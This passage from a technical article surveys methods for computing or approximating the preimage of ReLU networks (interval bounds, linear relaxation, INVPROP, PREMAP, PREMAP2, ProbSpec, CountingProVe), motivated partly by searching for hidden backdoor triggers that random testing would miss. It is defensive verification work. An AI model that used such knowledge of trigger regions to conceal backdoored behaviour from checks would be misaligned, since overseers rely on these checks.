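The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, (l, 0) and (u, u). The graph bends upward, so it never rises above this line. The lower line passes through the origin with any slope α from 0 to 1. It never rises above the graph, because αz is at most z when z is positive and at most 0 when z is negative.

We bound the output by working backward through the network. The output is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's values. To get a lower bound, we replace each value that has a positive weight with its lower line and each value that has a negative weight with its upper line, since subtracting something larger gives a smaller result. This leaves a linear expression in the weighted sums of that layer. Each of those sums is a linear expression in the previous layer's values, so we repeat the substitution until only the inputs remain. The minimum of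 a linear expression over a box is easy to find, because we can set each input to the lower end of its interval if its coefficient is positive and to the upper end if it is negative. For an upper bound, we swap the lines and find the maximum instead.

The box [0.45, 0.55]² shows how this handles an unstable unit. The second unit's weighted sum z = s − 1 runs from −0.1 to 0.1, so its upper line is 0.1(z + 0.1)/0.2, or (s − 0.9)/2. Since this unit has weight −2,

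g ≥ s − 2·(s − 0.9)/2 = 0.9.

The whole box is therefore inside the preimage. For the upper bound we use the lower line, which gives g ≤ s − 2α(s − 1). This bound is s when α = 0 and 2 − s when α = 1, and both can reach 1.1. With α = 1/2 the bound is 1 everywhere, which is the true maximum of g. The slope α greatly affects how tight the bound is, but any slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound.

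| Box | Intervals | Linear relaxation, best α | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 0.4]² | [0, 0.8] | [0, 0.8] | outside |
| [0.45, 0.5]² | [0.9, 1] | [0.9, 1] | inside |
| [0.5, 0.55]² | [0.8, 1.1] | [0.9, 1] | inside |
| [0.45, 0.55]² | [0.7, 1.1] | [0.9, 1] | inside |
| [0, 1]² | [−2, 2] | [0, 1] | partly inside |

The range of [0, 1] in the last row leaves the square undecided, but the linear bounds can still rule out parts of it. On the whole square, α = 0 gives g ≤ s, so no point with s below 0.9 can show the behavior. With α = 1 we get g ≤ 2 − s, which rules out every point with s above 1.1. Together these two bounds give the strip itself as an outer approximation, without any cutting. The lower bound on the whole square is only g ≥ 0, which doesn't prove that any point is inside.

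Different tools choose α differently. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) describes two well-known methods, DeepPoly and CROWN, as mathematically identical. Both typically set α to 0 or 1 for each unit, depending on l and u. The triangle relaxation keeps the lower lines for both α = 0 and α = 1, which is tighter, but the number of constraints can grow exponentially with the depth of the network.

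### How much tighter are the bounds in practice?

*Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks via Efficient Partitioning* (Everett, Habibi and How, 2020) compares interval bounds with CROWN bounds, both on the full input box and after splitting it. The paper uses them to estimate the box's image, the set of outputs it can produce, and an inclusion function for set inversion needs the same bounds. It measures error as the extra area of the estimated output set relative to the true one.

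For a network with two inputs and one hidden layer of 100 units, the box that intervals put around the outputs had an error of about 78, compared with 3.3 for CROWN. Splitting the input into smaller pieces and allowing 100 evaluations on them reduced the error to about 4 for intervals and 0.012 for CROWN. Random samples of the network's true outputs determined which pieces to split.

The result was more extreme for a deeper network with two inputs, where a small error required both tighter bounds and splitting. Without splitting, the error was about 8 billion for intervals and 242,000 for CROWN. The best splitting strategy reduced the interval error only to about 270 million, but it reduced the CROWN error to 0.12.

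Linear bounds and splitting help each other because the linear bounds lose accuracy only at unstable units. At such a unit, the upper line is furthest from the ReLU at z = 0, where the gap is −lu/(u − l). Smaller boxes bring l and u closer together, which narrows the gap, and the gap disappears once the unit becomes stable. When all units are stable, the bound is exact on the whole box, whatever its size. Interval bounds can be loose even then, as the box [0.5, 0.55]² showed.

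Choosing carefully where to split also saves computation. In *Reachable Set Estimation for Neural Network Control Systems* (2020), Xiang, Tran and colleagues used plain interval arithmetic but let simulations of the network guide the splitting. On a robot arm, this gave the same result as one of their earlier methods with about 3% of the computation. The simulations only affect where to split, so the bounds remain guaranteed. However, these savings were on problems with few inputs, and they may not carry over to images, which have thousands of pixel values to split along.

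### What intervals cannot prove

In the last section, rewriting x − x² so that x appeared only once made its interval bound exact. *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) proved that it is often impossible to do the same with a network by finding another one that computes the same function and is easier to analyze.

One example uses three points on a line, at −2, 0 and 2. A network should give a negative output at the outer two and a positive output at the middle one. It should also keep the right sign around each point up to halfway to the next, so the output should be positive everywhere between −1 and 1. A network with one hidden layer can do this easily with a tent-shaped output. But for any ReLU network, whatever its shape, there is some interval around one of the points, stopping short of halfway, on which interval analysis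 cannot prove that the sign is right.

The proof rests on a more general theorem. If a ReLU network takes the same value at several points, then the smallest box containing those points has a smaller box strictly inside it whose computed range includes that value, even if the network never takes that value there. In the three-point problem, the output is continuous and has to change sign at −1 and at 1, so it equals zero at both. There is therefore an interval strictly between −1 and 1 for which the analysis cannot exclude zero, although the true output is positive throughout.

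The theorem applies to the strip example. The function g equals 0.9 at (0.45, 0.45) and (0.55, 0.55), and it is larger at every point strictly inside the box between them. For any ReLU network that computes g, there is a box inside this one where the interval lower bound is 0.9 or less, even though the true minimum is higher.

Mirman and colleagues prove a stronger result for networks with one hidden layer. They consider points at 2, 4, 6 and so on with alternating signs, and require an interval proof that the network's output has the right sign everywhere within a distance α of each point. Here α is a distance of at most 1 rather than a slope. No such network allows this proof for 2/α + 5 or more points, with 2/α rounded up. With α = 0.5, nine points are already too many, even though the regions around neighboring points are one unit apart.

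I̶n̶t̶e̶r̶v̶a̶l̶s̶ 

These theorems concern proofs made in a single pass over a region. They show that some cutting is unavoidable, but set inversion can still succeed because SIVIA can cut the region up and bound each piece separately. Baader and colleagues also recount a positive result. For any continuous function on a closed, bounded domain and any tolerance, some ReLU network approximates the function with interval bounds accurate to within that tolerance. This matters to people who train networks to be easy to verify, but it doesn't help much with a suspected backdoor, where the analyst has to take the network as it is.

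Linear relaxation escapes the particular obstacle in the strip example, because it can be exact for functions of one variable that bend in only one direction, such as the tent. With two variables it runs into limits of its own. Baader and colleagues show this for the larger of two numbers, which a network can compute as

max(x, y) = y + ReLU(x − y).

On the unit square, x − y runs from −1 to 1, so the upper line for the ReLU is (x − y + 1)/2. Adding y gives an upper bound of (x + y + 1)/2, which reaches 1.5 at the corner (1, 1), while the true maximum is 1. The exact range is easy to find because the function never decreases in either input, so its extremes are at two opposite corners. Yet no finite ReLU network that computes this function has exact bounds on every box, even with the triangle relaxation.

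The triangle relaxation is the tightest that treats each unit separately. Relaxing several units together captures some of the relations between them, but *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (2024) proves that these methods are also incomplete, regardless of the resources used. They become complete if the domain is divided into suitable convex polytopes (flat-faced pieces). For max(x, y), cutting the square along the diagonal x = y is enough, because the function equals x on one side and y on the other.

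### Computing the preimage exactly

Exact methods keep dividing the inputs until every ReLU stays on one side of zero within each region. They then invert the linear function in each region and take the union of the results. Matoba and Fleuret do this backward from the output, one layer at a time, in *Exact Preimages of Neural Network Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*.

If a target set is described by linear inequalities Ay ≤ b and a layer computes y = Wx + c, the inputs that land in the target are those with AWx ≤ b − Ac, which is another set of linear inequalities. In a ReLU layer with n units, each unit's weighted sum may be positive or negative, so there are 2ⁿ possible sign patterns. For each pattern, the method sets the negative units to zero, keeps the positive ones, and adds inequalities that restrict the inputs to that pattern. The preimage is the union of the 2ⁿ resulting sets,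 many of which may be empty.

For the strip, the target is ReLU(z₁) − 2·ReLU(z₂) ≥ 0.9, with z₁ = s and z₂ = s − 1. There are four sign patterns:

- Both positive: z₁ − 2z₂ ≥ 0.9. Substituting s gives 2 − s ≥ 0.9, so this piece is 1 ≤ s ≤ 1.1.
- Only z₁ positive: z₁ ≥ 0.9, so this piece is 0.9 ≤ s ≤ 1.
- Only z₂ positive: −2z₂ ≥ 0.9, which is impossible.
- Both negative: 0 ≥ 0.9, which is impossible.

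The two surviving pieces each have an area of 0.095 and together form the exact strip. No region is left undecided, and there is no need for ever smaller boxes near the boundary.

The approach also works for layers other than plain ReLU layers. Matoba and Fleuret point out that convolution, the main operation in many image classifiers, is linear, and that max-pooling, which keeps the largest of several values, can be rewritten with ReLUs. Softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, isn't piecewise linear, but it never changes which score is largest, so an analyst who only needs the winning class can leave it out.

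The application was a network that advises pilots how to turn when another aircraft comes close. Earlier work had checked such networks by dividing the space of encounters into small cells and assuming the worst case in each, so a cell that straddled the border between two kinds of advice counted as producing both. With 40 cells along each of the three dimensions, at least 5.1% of cells straddled a border, and with 200 it was still 1.0%. The resulting overestimate grows over time because every wrongly included position leads to further positions at the next step. Exact preimages of the five kinds of advice avoid this error.

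Forets and Schilling (2023), in *The inverse problem for neural networks*, give an example closer to the search for hidden behavior. They trained a small network to imitate x²/20 for inputs between −20 and 20, where the true outputs never exceed 20. They then computed which inputs make the network output a value between 100 and 105, and found two intervals, from about −80.9 to −77.4 and from about 68.5 to 71.5. For the real parabola, the inputs would be near ±45. Testers would not have known to look in the two intervals, because they lie far outside the training data. The same method showed that the preimage of the negative numbers is empty, which proves that the network never outputs one.

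Forets and Schilling also point out that the underlying result is old. Maire published an algorithm for carrying polyhedra backward through a network when few people used piecewise linear units, and much of the later work on inverting networks seems to have been done without knowledge of it.

### Why the number of pieces explodes

The units in hidden layers of sizes N₁, N₂, … have 2^(N₁ + N₂ + …) possible sign patterns. The parking-lot network from the first section has two hidden layers of 10 units, so it has about a million. A network with 300 hidden units has about 10⁹⁰. *An Analytical Approach to Compute the Exact Preimage of Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (2022) gives a larger count for its own construction, with an extra factor of two for every input.

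Most of these patterns may never occur. In the parking-lot network, each unit of the first layer switches on or off along a straight line in the square. Ten lines divide a plane into at most 56 regions, far fewer than 2¹⁰ = 1,024. The second layer can divide each of these into at most 56 smaller regions, for at most 3,136 in total. Forets and Schilling likewise found that most of the sets were empty in networks with many units per layer. An algorithm that discards empty sets early can therefore do much less work than the formula suggests.

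This saving depends on having few input dimensions. Ten flat cuts through a space with ten or more dimensions can produce all 1,024 regions, because each cut can pass through every region made by the others. An image has thousands of dimensions, so geometry no longer rules out most patterns in a layer of ordinary width.

It is also hard to predict how bad the problem will be for a particular network. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, proved that counting the linear regions is intractable in general, even with one hidden layer. With two or more, even approximating the count is hard.

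One option is to approximate instead of computing all the pieces. Forets and Schilling suggest following only one set backward at each layer, and trying another if it turns out to be empty, which yields an inner approximation. For an outer approximation, they enclosed the intermediate sets in boxes. On a small network, this was about 100 times faster than the exact calculation but visibly coarser. Zhang and colleagues also approximate, using linear relaxation to bound many sign patterns at once and splitting only where the bounds are too loose.

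## How do current tools compute a network's preimage?

Like SIVIA, current tools repeatedly bound a region and split it when the bounds are too loose. They compute the bounds with linear relaxation, and most replace boxes with polytopes, whose flat faces can lie at any angle. The tools differ mainly in where they split regions and what they tighten between splits.

### Outer approximations from flat boundaries

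*Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* (Kotha, Brix et al., 2023) introduced INVPROP, which builds an outer approximation of the preimage from flat boundaries. For a direction c (a vector with one number per input coordinate), let m be the smallest value of c · x over the preimage. Every input x in the preimage then satisfies c · x ≥ m, so we can discard everything on the other side of that boundary. Repeating this for many directions leaves a convex region (one without dents or holes) that contains the whole preimage. If we only know a lower bound on m, the boundary may be further out than necessary, but the region still contains the preimage.

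The task is therefore to solve, or at least to bound from below,

minimize c · x over all x in C with f(x) in Y.

Solving this exactly is NP-complete for ReLU networks. The triangle relaxation turns it into a linear program, which is much easier to solve. INVPROP has to solve similar problems many times for every hidden unit, and a standard solver would be too slow, so INVPROP uses the dual of the linear program instead. The dual gives a valid lower bound even if the search for the best one stops early.

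The dual moves the condition on the output into the quantity we minimize. Suppose the target is h(x) ≤ 0, where h is a linear function of the network's output. For any γ ≥ 0, γh(x) ≤ 0 on the preimage, so c · x + γh(x) is at most c · x there. The minimum of c · x + γh(x) over the entire domain is therefore at most m. This problem has no condition on the output, so ordinary linear relaxation can give a lower bound on its minimum. INVPROP then adjusts γ and the slopes α by gradient ascent to raise that bound.

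In the tent network from the last section, s = x₁ + x₂ and the behavior is g ≥ 0.9, so h = 0.9 − g. For the direction (1, 1), c · x is s, and with γ = 1 we bound s + 0.9 − g from below. Linear relaxation gave g ≤ s on the whole square, so this expression is at least 0.9, and every input in the preimage has s ≥ 0.9. The opposite direction uses g ≤ 2 − s and gives s ≤ 1.1. These two boundaries enclose exactly the strip. Directions along the axes would not have ruled out any inputs, because the strip touches all four sides of the square and the smallest box around it is the square itself.

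Kotha and colleagues used 40 evenly spaced directions for problems with two inputs. Evenly spaced directions can't cover all angles when there are many inputs. For those problems, Kotha and colleagues expect the method to work best with plain boxes, which need only two directions per input.

The linear bounds also depend on the range of each hidden unit, and over a whole domain these ranges are usually so wide that the bounds are almost useless. INVPROP's main contribution is to use the target to narrow the ranges. Only inputs in the preimage matter, so it can ignore any hidden value that no such input produces. In the tent network, s − 1 runs from −1 to 1 on the square but only from −0.1 to 0.1 on the strip, which shrinks the largest gap between the ReLU and its upper line from 0.5 to 0.05.

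The target and the domain together can bound a unit's weighted sum far more tightly than either does alone. Kotha and colleagues give the example ReLU(x) + ReLU(x + 1), with x between −2 and 2 and a target output between 1 and 1.02. The domain alone limits the first unit's weighted sum to [−2, 2], and the target alone limits it to at most 1.02. Together they limit it to [0, 0.01].

Since a unit's range now depends on later layers as well as earlier ones, a single pass through the network isn't enough. INVPROP works from the last layer to the first and repeats this until the bounds stop improving. Like Thrun's rule extraction, it narrows ranges in both directions, but it doesn't need a linear programming solver. On one 21-layer network, repetition narrowed the hidden ranges about 100-fold and shrank the outer approximation about 10,000-fold.

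This method's computing time grows with the square of the network's depth, while that of ordinary bound propagation grows linearly. For larger networks, Kotha and colleagues therefore applied the target only to the layers nearest the output. When they did this for the last two hidden layers of an object detector with 167,000 units, α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier, proved 54 of 116 difficult properties, up from 48. But these were robustness properties, which only require showing that no input near a given image produces a wrong output, not mapping a preimage.

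### States that lead to a collision

Kotha and colleagues tried INVPROP on backward reachability, the control problem of finding the states from which a system will end up in a given region. In their first test, a network controls an object with a position and a velocity, and the region to avoid is a small box of states. They looked for all states that lead into the box ten steps later.

To do this, they chained ten copies of the controller and the equations of motion into one 21-layer network and inverted the whole network. Going back one step at a time would have accumulated errors, because each step would have started from the previous outer approximation.

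ReBreach-LP, the best earlier method available, returned a region about 4,000 times as large as the true set, even though it divided the input space into parts. INVPROP returned a region 1.46 times as large as the true set without dividing the input space. The claim that INVPROP is more than 2,500 times tighter is based on this comparison. INVPROP took 17.9 seconds, compared with 42.9 for ReBreach-LP, on a server with two Xeon Gold 6138 processors.

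The other test used a drone with six state variables, three of them for its position. Kotha and colleagues wanted to prove that the drone would not hit an obstacle from a certain range of starting states, and bounded the dangerous positions with a box. ReBreach-LP divided the target into 15,625 parts and took 662 seconds to produce a box with a volume of 0.064. INVPROP took 214 seconds to produce one with a volume of 0.0000249. Kotha and colleagues call the second box 257 times tighter, but the two volumes differ by a factor of about 2,570.

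Their third experiment is closer to the search for unexpected behavior. They trained a small classifier on two clusters of points in the plane and used points far from both clusters to teach it an additional score for unfamiliar inputs. Then they asked which inputs the network accepts as familiar. A preimage that extended far beyond the clusters would mean that the network confidently classifies inputs unlike the ones it was trained to classify.

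| Method | Volume relative to the preimage | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Exact minimization, one region | 1.47 | 1,562 s |
| INVPROP, one region | 4.39 | 3.8 s |
| INVPROP, domain cut into four | 1.14 | 12.0 s |

Even exact minimization left the region 47% too large. The preimage isn't convex, so any convex region containing it must also include some of the space between the clusters. Cutting the domain into four parts and bounding each separately avoided this and worked better than solving the uncut problem exactly.

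### Inner and outer polytopes with PREMAP

INVPROP was designed to compute outer approximations. To get an inner approximation from it, one can compute an outer approximation of the inputs that miss the target and remove it from the domain. PREMAP, the tool used in the parking-lot example, computes both kinds directly and represents each as a union of non-overlapping polytopes.

PREMAP builds the polytopes from linear bounds. For each inequality that defines the target, it bounds the network's score from below and above by linear functions of the input. An input is certainly in the preimage if all the lower bounds are at least zero, so these conditions define an inner polytope. Any input with a negative upper bound is certainly outside the preimage, and removing all such inputs leaves an outer polytope, where every upper bound is at least zero.

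In the parking example, the border between lots 1 and 3 should be near x₂ = 1. The first round of bounds on the whole square proves that lot 1 scores at least as high as lot 3 wherever x₂ ≤ 0.63 + 0.33x₁, and that lot 3 wins wherever x₂ > 1.18 − 0.01x₁. Along the left edge of the square, points with x₂ between 0.63 and 1.18 remain undecided.

PREMAP then narrows the undecided region, starting with the whole domain as a single piece:

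1. Compute the linear bounds and the polytope for each new piece.
2. Draw random points in the piece and use them to estimate the difference in volume between the polytope and the preimage.
3. Cut the piece with the largest difference in two, and return to step 1 with both halves.
4. Stop when the polytopes reach a chosen volume, such as 90% of the preimage's estimated volume, or when the iterations run out.

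The polytopes are valid after every round, so an engineer can stop at any time and keep the result.

Zhang and colleagues also changed what the slopes α are for. A verifier picks slopes that improve the bound at the worst point of a region, because a single bad input is enough to break a property. PREMAP picks slopes that make an inner polytope as large as possible, or an outer one as small as possible. It can't do this by counting how many random points fall inside, because a tiny change in a slope usually leaves the count the same and gives no hint about which way to go. Instead, for N random points x₁, …, x_N, it estimates the share of the piece inside the polytope as

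(1/N) · Σⱼ σ(minᵢ gᵢ(xⱼ)),

where the gᵢ are the linear bounds and σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. A point just outside the polytope contributes almost as much as one just inside, so the formula rewards slopes that bring the boundary closer to it. (PREMAP also replaces the minimum with a smooth approximation.)

The random points guide the search, but the linear bounds alone prove that a polytope is correct. If the behavior fills so little of a piece that no random point triggers it, the estimated difference for an inner approximation is zero, and the piece goes to the end of the queue. This is a weakness when looking for a trigger that occupies a tiny part of the domain.

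On the parking task, Matoba and Fleuret's exact method took 53 minutes on average and produced 13 polytopes. PREMAP took 1.1 seconds and covered 94.5% of the preimage with four polytopes. PREMAP's outer approximation was 8.1% larger than the preimage, while INVPROP's was 5.9% larger than the preimage and slightly faster to compute.

PREMAP did better than INVPROP on larger controllers. In one task, Dubins rejoin, a network with eight inputs steers an aircraft back into formation with another. For an inner approximation, PREMAP reached 77% coverage in 13 seconds, while an updated version of INVPROP reached 44% in 361 seconds. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to how PREMAP selects and cuts pieces, and suggest combining its cuts with INVPROP's tighter bounds.

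A preimage map can show where a network behaves as required when a verifier reports that it doesn't always do so. In a cart-pole task, a network pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole. For one region of states, the verifier α,β-CROWN reported that the network doesn't always choose the required action. PREMAP returned two polytopes in which the network always chooses that action, covering 94.9% of the states where it does so.

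### Cutting inputs or cutting neurons

PREMAP has two ways to split a piece. Input splitting halves the range of one input variable, as SIVIA does. Neuron splitting picks an unstable unit and separates the inputs that switch it on from those that switch it off. The unit is linear on each side, so its relaxation error disappears.

In the tent network, only the unit with weighted sum s − 1 is unstable. Splitting on it divides the square along the diagonal s = 1, which gives the same two pieces of the strip as the exact method.

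Input splitting needs many more pieces because no horizontal or vertical cut follows the diagonal. Suppose we keep dividing squares into quarters. In a square of width w with the diagonal running through two of its corners, the best linear lower bound on g is 1 − w, so we can't prove g ≥ 0.9 until w is at most 0.1. We first reach that at w = 1/16, with 16 squares along the diagonal. Including the squares left over from earlier divisions, we need 46 pieces to recover the strip exactly.

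For networks with many units but few inputs, however, input splitting usually wins. Halving an input's range narrows the ranges of many hidden units at once and may make several of them stable, while a neuron split is only sure to stabilize one. Zhang and colleagues compared the two on small regions with a target coverage of 75%:

| Task | Polytopes, input splitting | Polytopes, neuron splitting |
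|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 3 | 106 |
| Lunar lander | 36 | 134 |
| Dubins rejoin | 2 | 226 |

Neuron splitting was still faster on the lunar lander, taking 14 seconds against 35, because PREMAP chooses which input to cut by trying every input and computing new polytopes for each. Early on, these polytopes may all be empty, so comparing their volumes doesn't show which cut is best. Scoring the cuts with σ, which also measures how close the bounds are to including each point, roughly halved the average computing time for the controllers.

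Trying a cut on every input is impractical for images. A 28-by-28 digit image has 784 inputs, and computing polytopes for hundreds of possible cuts in parallel can exceed a graphics processor's memory. Halving every input once would produce 2⁷⁸⁴ pieces. Neuron splitting avoids this because the number of possible cuts depends on the network's units, many of which may already be stable. Zhang and colleagues also prove that neuron splitting can always settle whether a ReLU network shows a behavior on at least a given share of a region, because the network has finitely many units to split.

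Fixing one neuron as on or off can also stop other neurons from reaching their extreme values. PREMAP accounts for this with multipliers that work like INVPROP's γ but enforce the split instead of the target. On a digit image in which every pixel could change by up to 0.09, neuron splitting reached 16.5% coverage without the multipliers and 75.1% with them.

### Why PREMAP scores 27% in one paper and 76% in another

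Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification*, report that PREMAP with neuron splitting reached 27% coverage on the cart-pole task after ten minutes. Zhang and colleagues had reported about 76% for the same controller and the same action, pushing left, but they used input splitting.

The size of the region doesn't explain the difference. Zhang and colleagues got 76.6% when the pole's angular velocity ranged from −2 to −1, and 75.5% in 31 seconds on the larger range from −2 to 0, which Björklund and colleagues also used. PREMAP stopped both times because it had reached its 75% target. Neither figure therefore measures the most it could achieve, while the 27% is the result it had when time ran out.

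Björklund and colleagues chose neuron splitting, even for tasks better suited to input splitting, because they wanted to improve the version that can handle images. Their tool, PREMAP2, changes several parts of that version.

### What PREMAP2 changes

After splitting on a neuron, PREMAP2 uses the split to tighten the bounds on earlier layers and on the inputs. Suppose both inputs of the tent network lie between 0.3 and 1, and we take the side where s < 1. Since x₂ is at least 0.3, x₁ must be below 0.7, and by the same reasoning so must x₂. The box shrinks from [0.3, 1]² to [0.3, 0.7]² without further splitting. This is the backward pass of a contractor, with linear bounds on each unit in place of exact formulas. PREMAP2 then also updates the bounds on layers after the split, which PREMAP mostly left unchanged to save time.

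PREMAP2 also chooses its splits differently. The original tool gave priority to units that divided the random points evenly, but an even division doesn't necessarily tighten the bounds. Björklund and colleagues tried many weighted combinations of ten scores, and the best combination used four that measure how loose a unit's relaxation is. One of the four is the gap −lu/(u − l) from the last section.

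PREMAP also ran short of random points because it drew them all at the start. Each split divides them between two pieces, so after ten even splits a piece has about a thousandth of the original number. PREMAP2 draws new points when a piece has too few. If random points from the whole domain rarely land in the piece, it starts from a point already inside, picks a random direction and moves to a random position on that line within the piece. Repeating this spreads the points evenly over the piece.

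If none of the random points in a piece show the behavior, PREMAP2 can also leave the piece out of an inner approximation without computing time-consuming bounds for it. If all of them do, it can keep the entire piece in an outer approximation. Neither shortcut can make the result wrong, although the first could leave out a small part of the preimage that the points missed.

Björklund and colleagues compared the tools on five control tasks, using neuron splitting for both and a limit of ten minutes. They ran them on four cores of an Intel Xeon 6252 processor. Their computer also had an RTX 2080 Ti graphics card, but the networks were so small that using it would have slowed things down. The coverage of the inner approximations, averaged over ten runs, was:

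| Task | Target | PREMAP | PREMAP2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 90% | 91.5% in 0.9 s | 100% in 0.2 s |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 90% | 90.5% in 3.9 s | 96.4% in 0.8 s |
| Lunar lander | 75% | 48.8% in 600 s | 75.0% in 30 s |
| Cart-pole | 75% | 26.6% in 600 s | 77.6% in 21 s |
| Dubins rejoin | 75% | 0% in 600 s | 46.5% in 596 s |

Outer approximations were easier, and both tools reached their targets on all five tasks. The largest difference in runtime was on Dubins rejoin, where PREMAP took 221 seconds and PREMAP2 took 2.

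PREMAP2's neuron splitting now does about as well on the cart-pole task as PREMAP's input splitting did. It is still clearly worse on Dubins rejoin, where it reached 46.5% after almost ten minutes. Zhang and colleagues reached 75% in 183 seconds on the same range of inputs by splitting the inputs, though the times come from separate experiments. For a controller with only eight inputs, input splitting is probably still the better method to try first.

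PREMAP2 can also handle patches that cover part of a photo. Björklund and colleagues switched off one change at a time on image classifiers to see which mattered. The new splitting scores helped most, and the shortcuts were also very useful. Tightening the earlier layers helped only a little because the extra computation used up some of the gain.

They also repeated Kotha and colleagues' experiment with familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Without a graphics processor, PREMAP2 took 2.9 seconds to find an outer approximation at most 10% larger than the preimage, and another 6.9 seconds to find an inner approximation that covered 90% of the preimage. INVPROP could identify only inputs that the network certainly rejects as unfamiliar, while PREMAP2 also identifies inputs that the network certainly accepts.

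### How certain are the volumes?

The polytopes are proven, but the coverage figures are estimated from random points and could be slightly off. PREMAP2 can compute confidence intervals for these figures by resampling its existing points with replacement, recomputing the volumes each time and measuring how much the results vary. With 2,000 points per piece, the interval was less than one percent wide for most of the image tasks.

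By default, all inputs in the domain count equally toward volume. PREMAP2 also accepts a prior, a function that weights some inputs more than others, for instance patches about as bright as the rest of the photo. The prior changes how much each part of the preimage counts toward the coverage, but not which inputs belong to the preimage. If most of the weight falls in a small area, only a few random points influence the estimates, which makes them unreliable.

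*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2025), later published as *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, presents a tool that Björklund and colleagues call ProbSpec. ProbSpec is close to SIVIA, but it computes linear bounds on each box and always splits the undecided box with the highest probability, since deciding that box would settle the most probability.

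For many common distributions, a formula gives the exact probability of a box, so ProbSpec doesn't need to sample random points. The total probability of the inside boxes is a lower bound on how often the behavior occurs. Subtracting the total for the outside boxes from 1 gives an upper bound. Both bounds are valid after every round, apart from rounding errors, which Boetius and colleagues don't address.

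ProbSpec also avoids trying every cut in full. It uses interval arithmetic, which is faster than linear relaxation, to guess which input is worth halving. In one study of the robustness of aircraft collision-avoidance networks, it averaged 21 seconds, compared with 33 minutes for an earlier tool, SpaceScanner.

To keep its probabilities exact, ProbSpec counts a box only once the bounds prove that the whole box is inside the preimage or the whole box is outside it. PREMAP can cut a piece at a slant and keep the part on one side, but ProbSpec has to approximate a slanted boundary with smaller and smaller boxes. In the tent network, some undecided boxes would always remain along the edges of the strip. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, 2026) presents a method that aims to place the cuts better. It samples points near the border between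 safe and unsafe inputs and uses them to build regression trees, which divide the domain along that border. It also returns a guaranteed range for the probability that the network is safe.

A fairness test by Björklund and colleagues shows the tradeoff between proven and estimated volumes. A small network predicts from five variables whether a person has a high income, and the test measures how much more often it predicts a high income for men than for women. ProbSpec ran for the full ten minutes and proved bounds of 46.4 to 55.4% for women and 63.3 to 70.8% for men, so the difference is between 7.9 and 24.4 percentage points. PREMAP2 took about half a minute for each group and estimated the difference at between 13.7 and 17.4 points, but with this prior its effective sample size was only 4 to 7% of the number of random points drawn.

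## Can counting and sampling replace proof?

The tools in the last section prove that every region they return lies inside or outside the preimage. Testing random inputs is much faster, and statistics can bound the resulting map's likely error. This is often good enough for behaviors that fill a sizable share of the domain, but usually not for a backdoor, because a trigger can occupy so little of the domain that random tests practically never hit it.

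### Counting violations

Marzari and colleagues call the problem of counting the inputs that violate a property #DNN-Verification, while AllDNN-Verification is the problem of finding all those inputs. To make the count finite, they round each coordinate to a few decimal places. They report the result as a violation rate, the share of the domain that violates the property.

Their exact method halves boxes as SIVIA does, but it checks each box with a standard verifier. A box's violation rate is 0% if the verifier proves that no input in it violates the property, and 100% if it proves that every input does. The method keeps halving only the boxes that contain both violating and satisfying inputs. The boxes with a rate of 100% form the preimage, and their sizes add up to the count.

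Exact counting took between 3.3 and 3.9 hours for three small networks, each with two inputs and two hidden layers of 32 units. With five inputs, it was still running after 24 hours. The counting problem is #P-complete, so a fast exact method is unlikely to exist.

CountingProVe, a randomized method, counts the inputs that violate a property exactly in only a small part of the domain and scales up the result. To choose that part, it samples violating inputs and cuts the domain so that about half of the samples lie on each side. It keeps one side at random, discards the other and cuts again. After s cuts, each violating input has a 2⁻ˢ probability of remaining. The count in the final part, multiplied by 2ˢ, therefore equals the true total on average.

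A single run can still overestimate the true rate. CountingProVe therefore divides each result by 2^β, for some small β > 0, so the average result is the true rate divided by 2^β. By Markov's inequality, a nonnegative quantity has at most a 1/c chance of exceeding c times its average. Setting c = 2^β shows that a run has at most a 2^(−β) chance of exceeding the true rate. The method makes t independent runs and keeps the lowest result, which is too high only if every run is too high, and the probability of that is at most 2^(−βt). Marzari and colleagues used β = 0.02 and t = 350, which gives a bound of 2⁻⁷, or about 0.8%.

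Applying the same method to the inputs that satisfy the property gives an upper bound on the violation rate. Badly placed cuts widen the gap between the bounds but don't invalidate them. For a two-input network with a true violation rate of 20.8%, CountingProVe returned a range of 19.7% to 22.6% in 42 minutes, while the exact count took 234 minutes. For a five-input network, CountingProVe took about two hours.

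CountingProVe does poorly when the true violation rate is zero. ACAS Xu is a set of 45 aircraft collision-avoidance networks that researchers often use to test verifiers. For one of these networks, a verifier proved in 74 seconds that no input violates a certain property. CountingProVe ran for about four hours and returned a range of 0 to 2.54%. With these settings, even perfectly balanced cuts would give an upper bound of 1.4%, because the method divides the safe share of 100% by 2^0.02, which gives 98.6%.

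### Sampled bounds instead of proven ones

Marzari and colleagues built ε-ProVe to find where the safe and unsafe inputs are. It works like SIVIA, except that it bounds the outputs for a box by running the network on 3,500 random points in it and taking the smallest and largest results.

Unlike interval and linear bounds, a sampled range can be narrower than the true range but never wider, so ε-ProVe may accept a box that contains exceptions.

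On the two-input networks, ε-ProVe found about 98 to 99% of the safe area in less than half a second. Marzari and colleagues then used an exact tool to check all 252 boxes it had returned for one network. They found violations in only two boxes, both very small, and the violations covered 0.03% and 0.05% of their areas.

### How many samples does a box need?

Suppose a fraction p of a box shows the behavior, and we test n points chosen uniformly and independently. The probability that all of them show it is pⁿ. If p is below some required purity R, this probability is below Rⁿ. We can therefore choose n so that Rⁿ equals a small number δ, and a box with a purity below R will pass the test with a probability of less than δ. Taking logarithms gives

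n = ln δ / ln R.

For δ = 0.001 and R = 0.995, n is about 1,380. If 1,380 random points from a box all show the behavior, we can be 99.9% confident that at least 99.5% of the box does.

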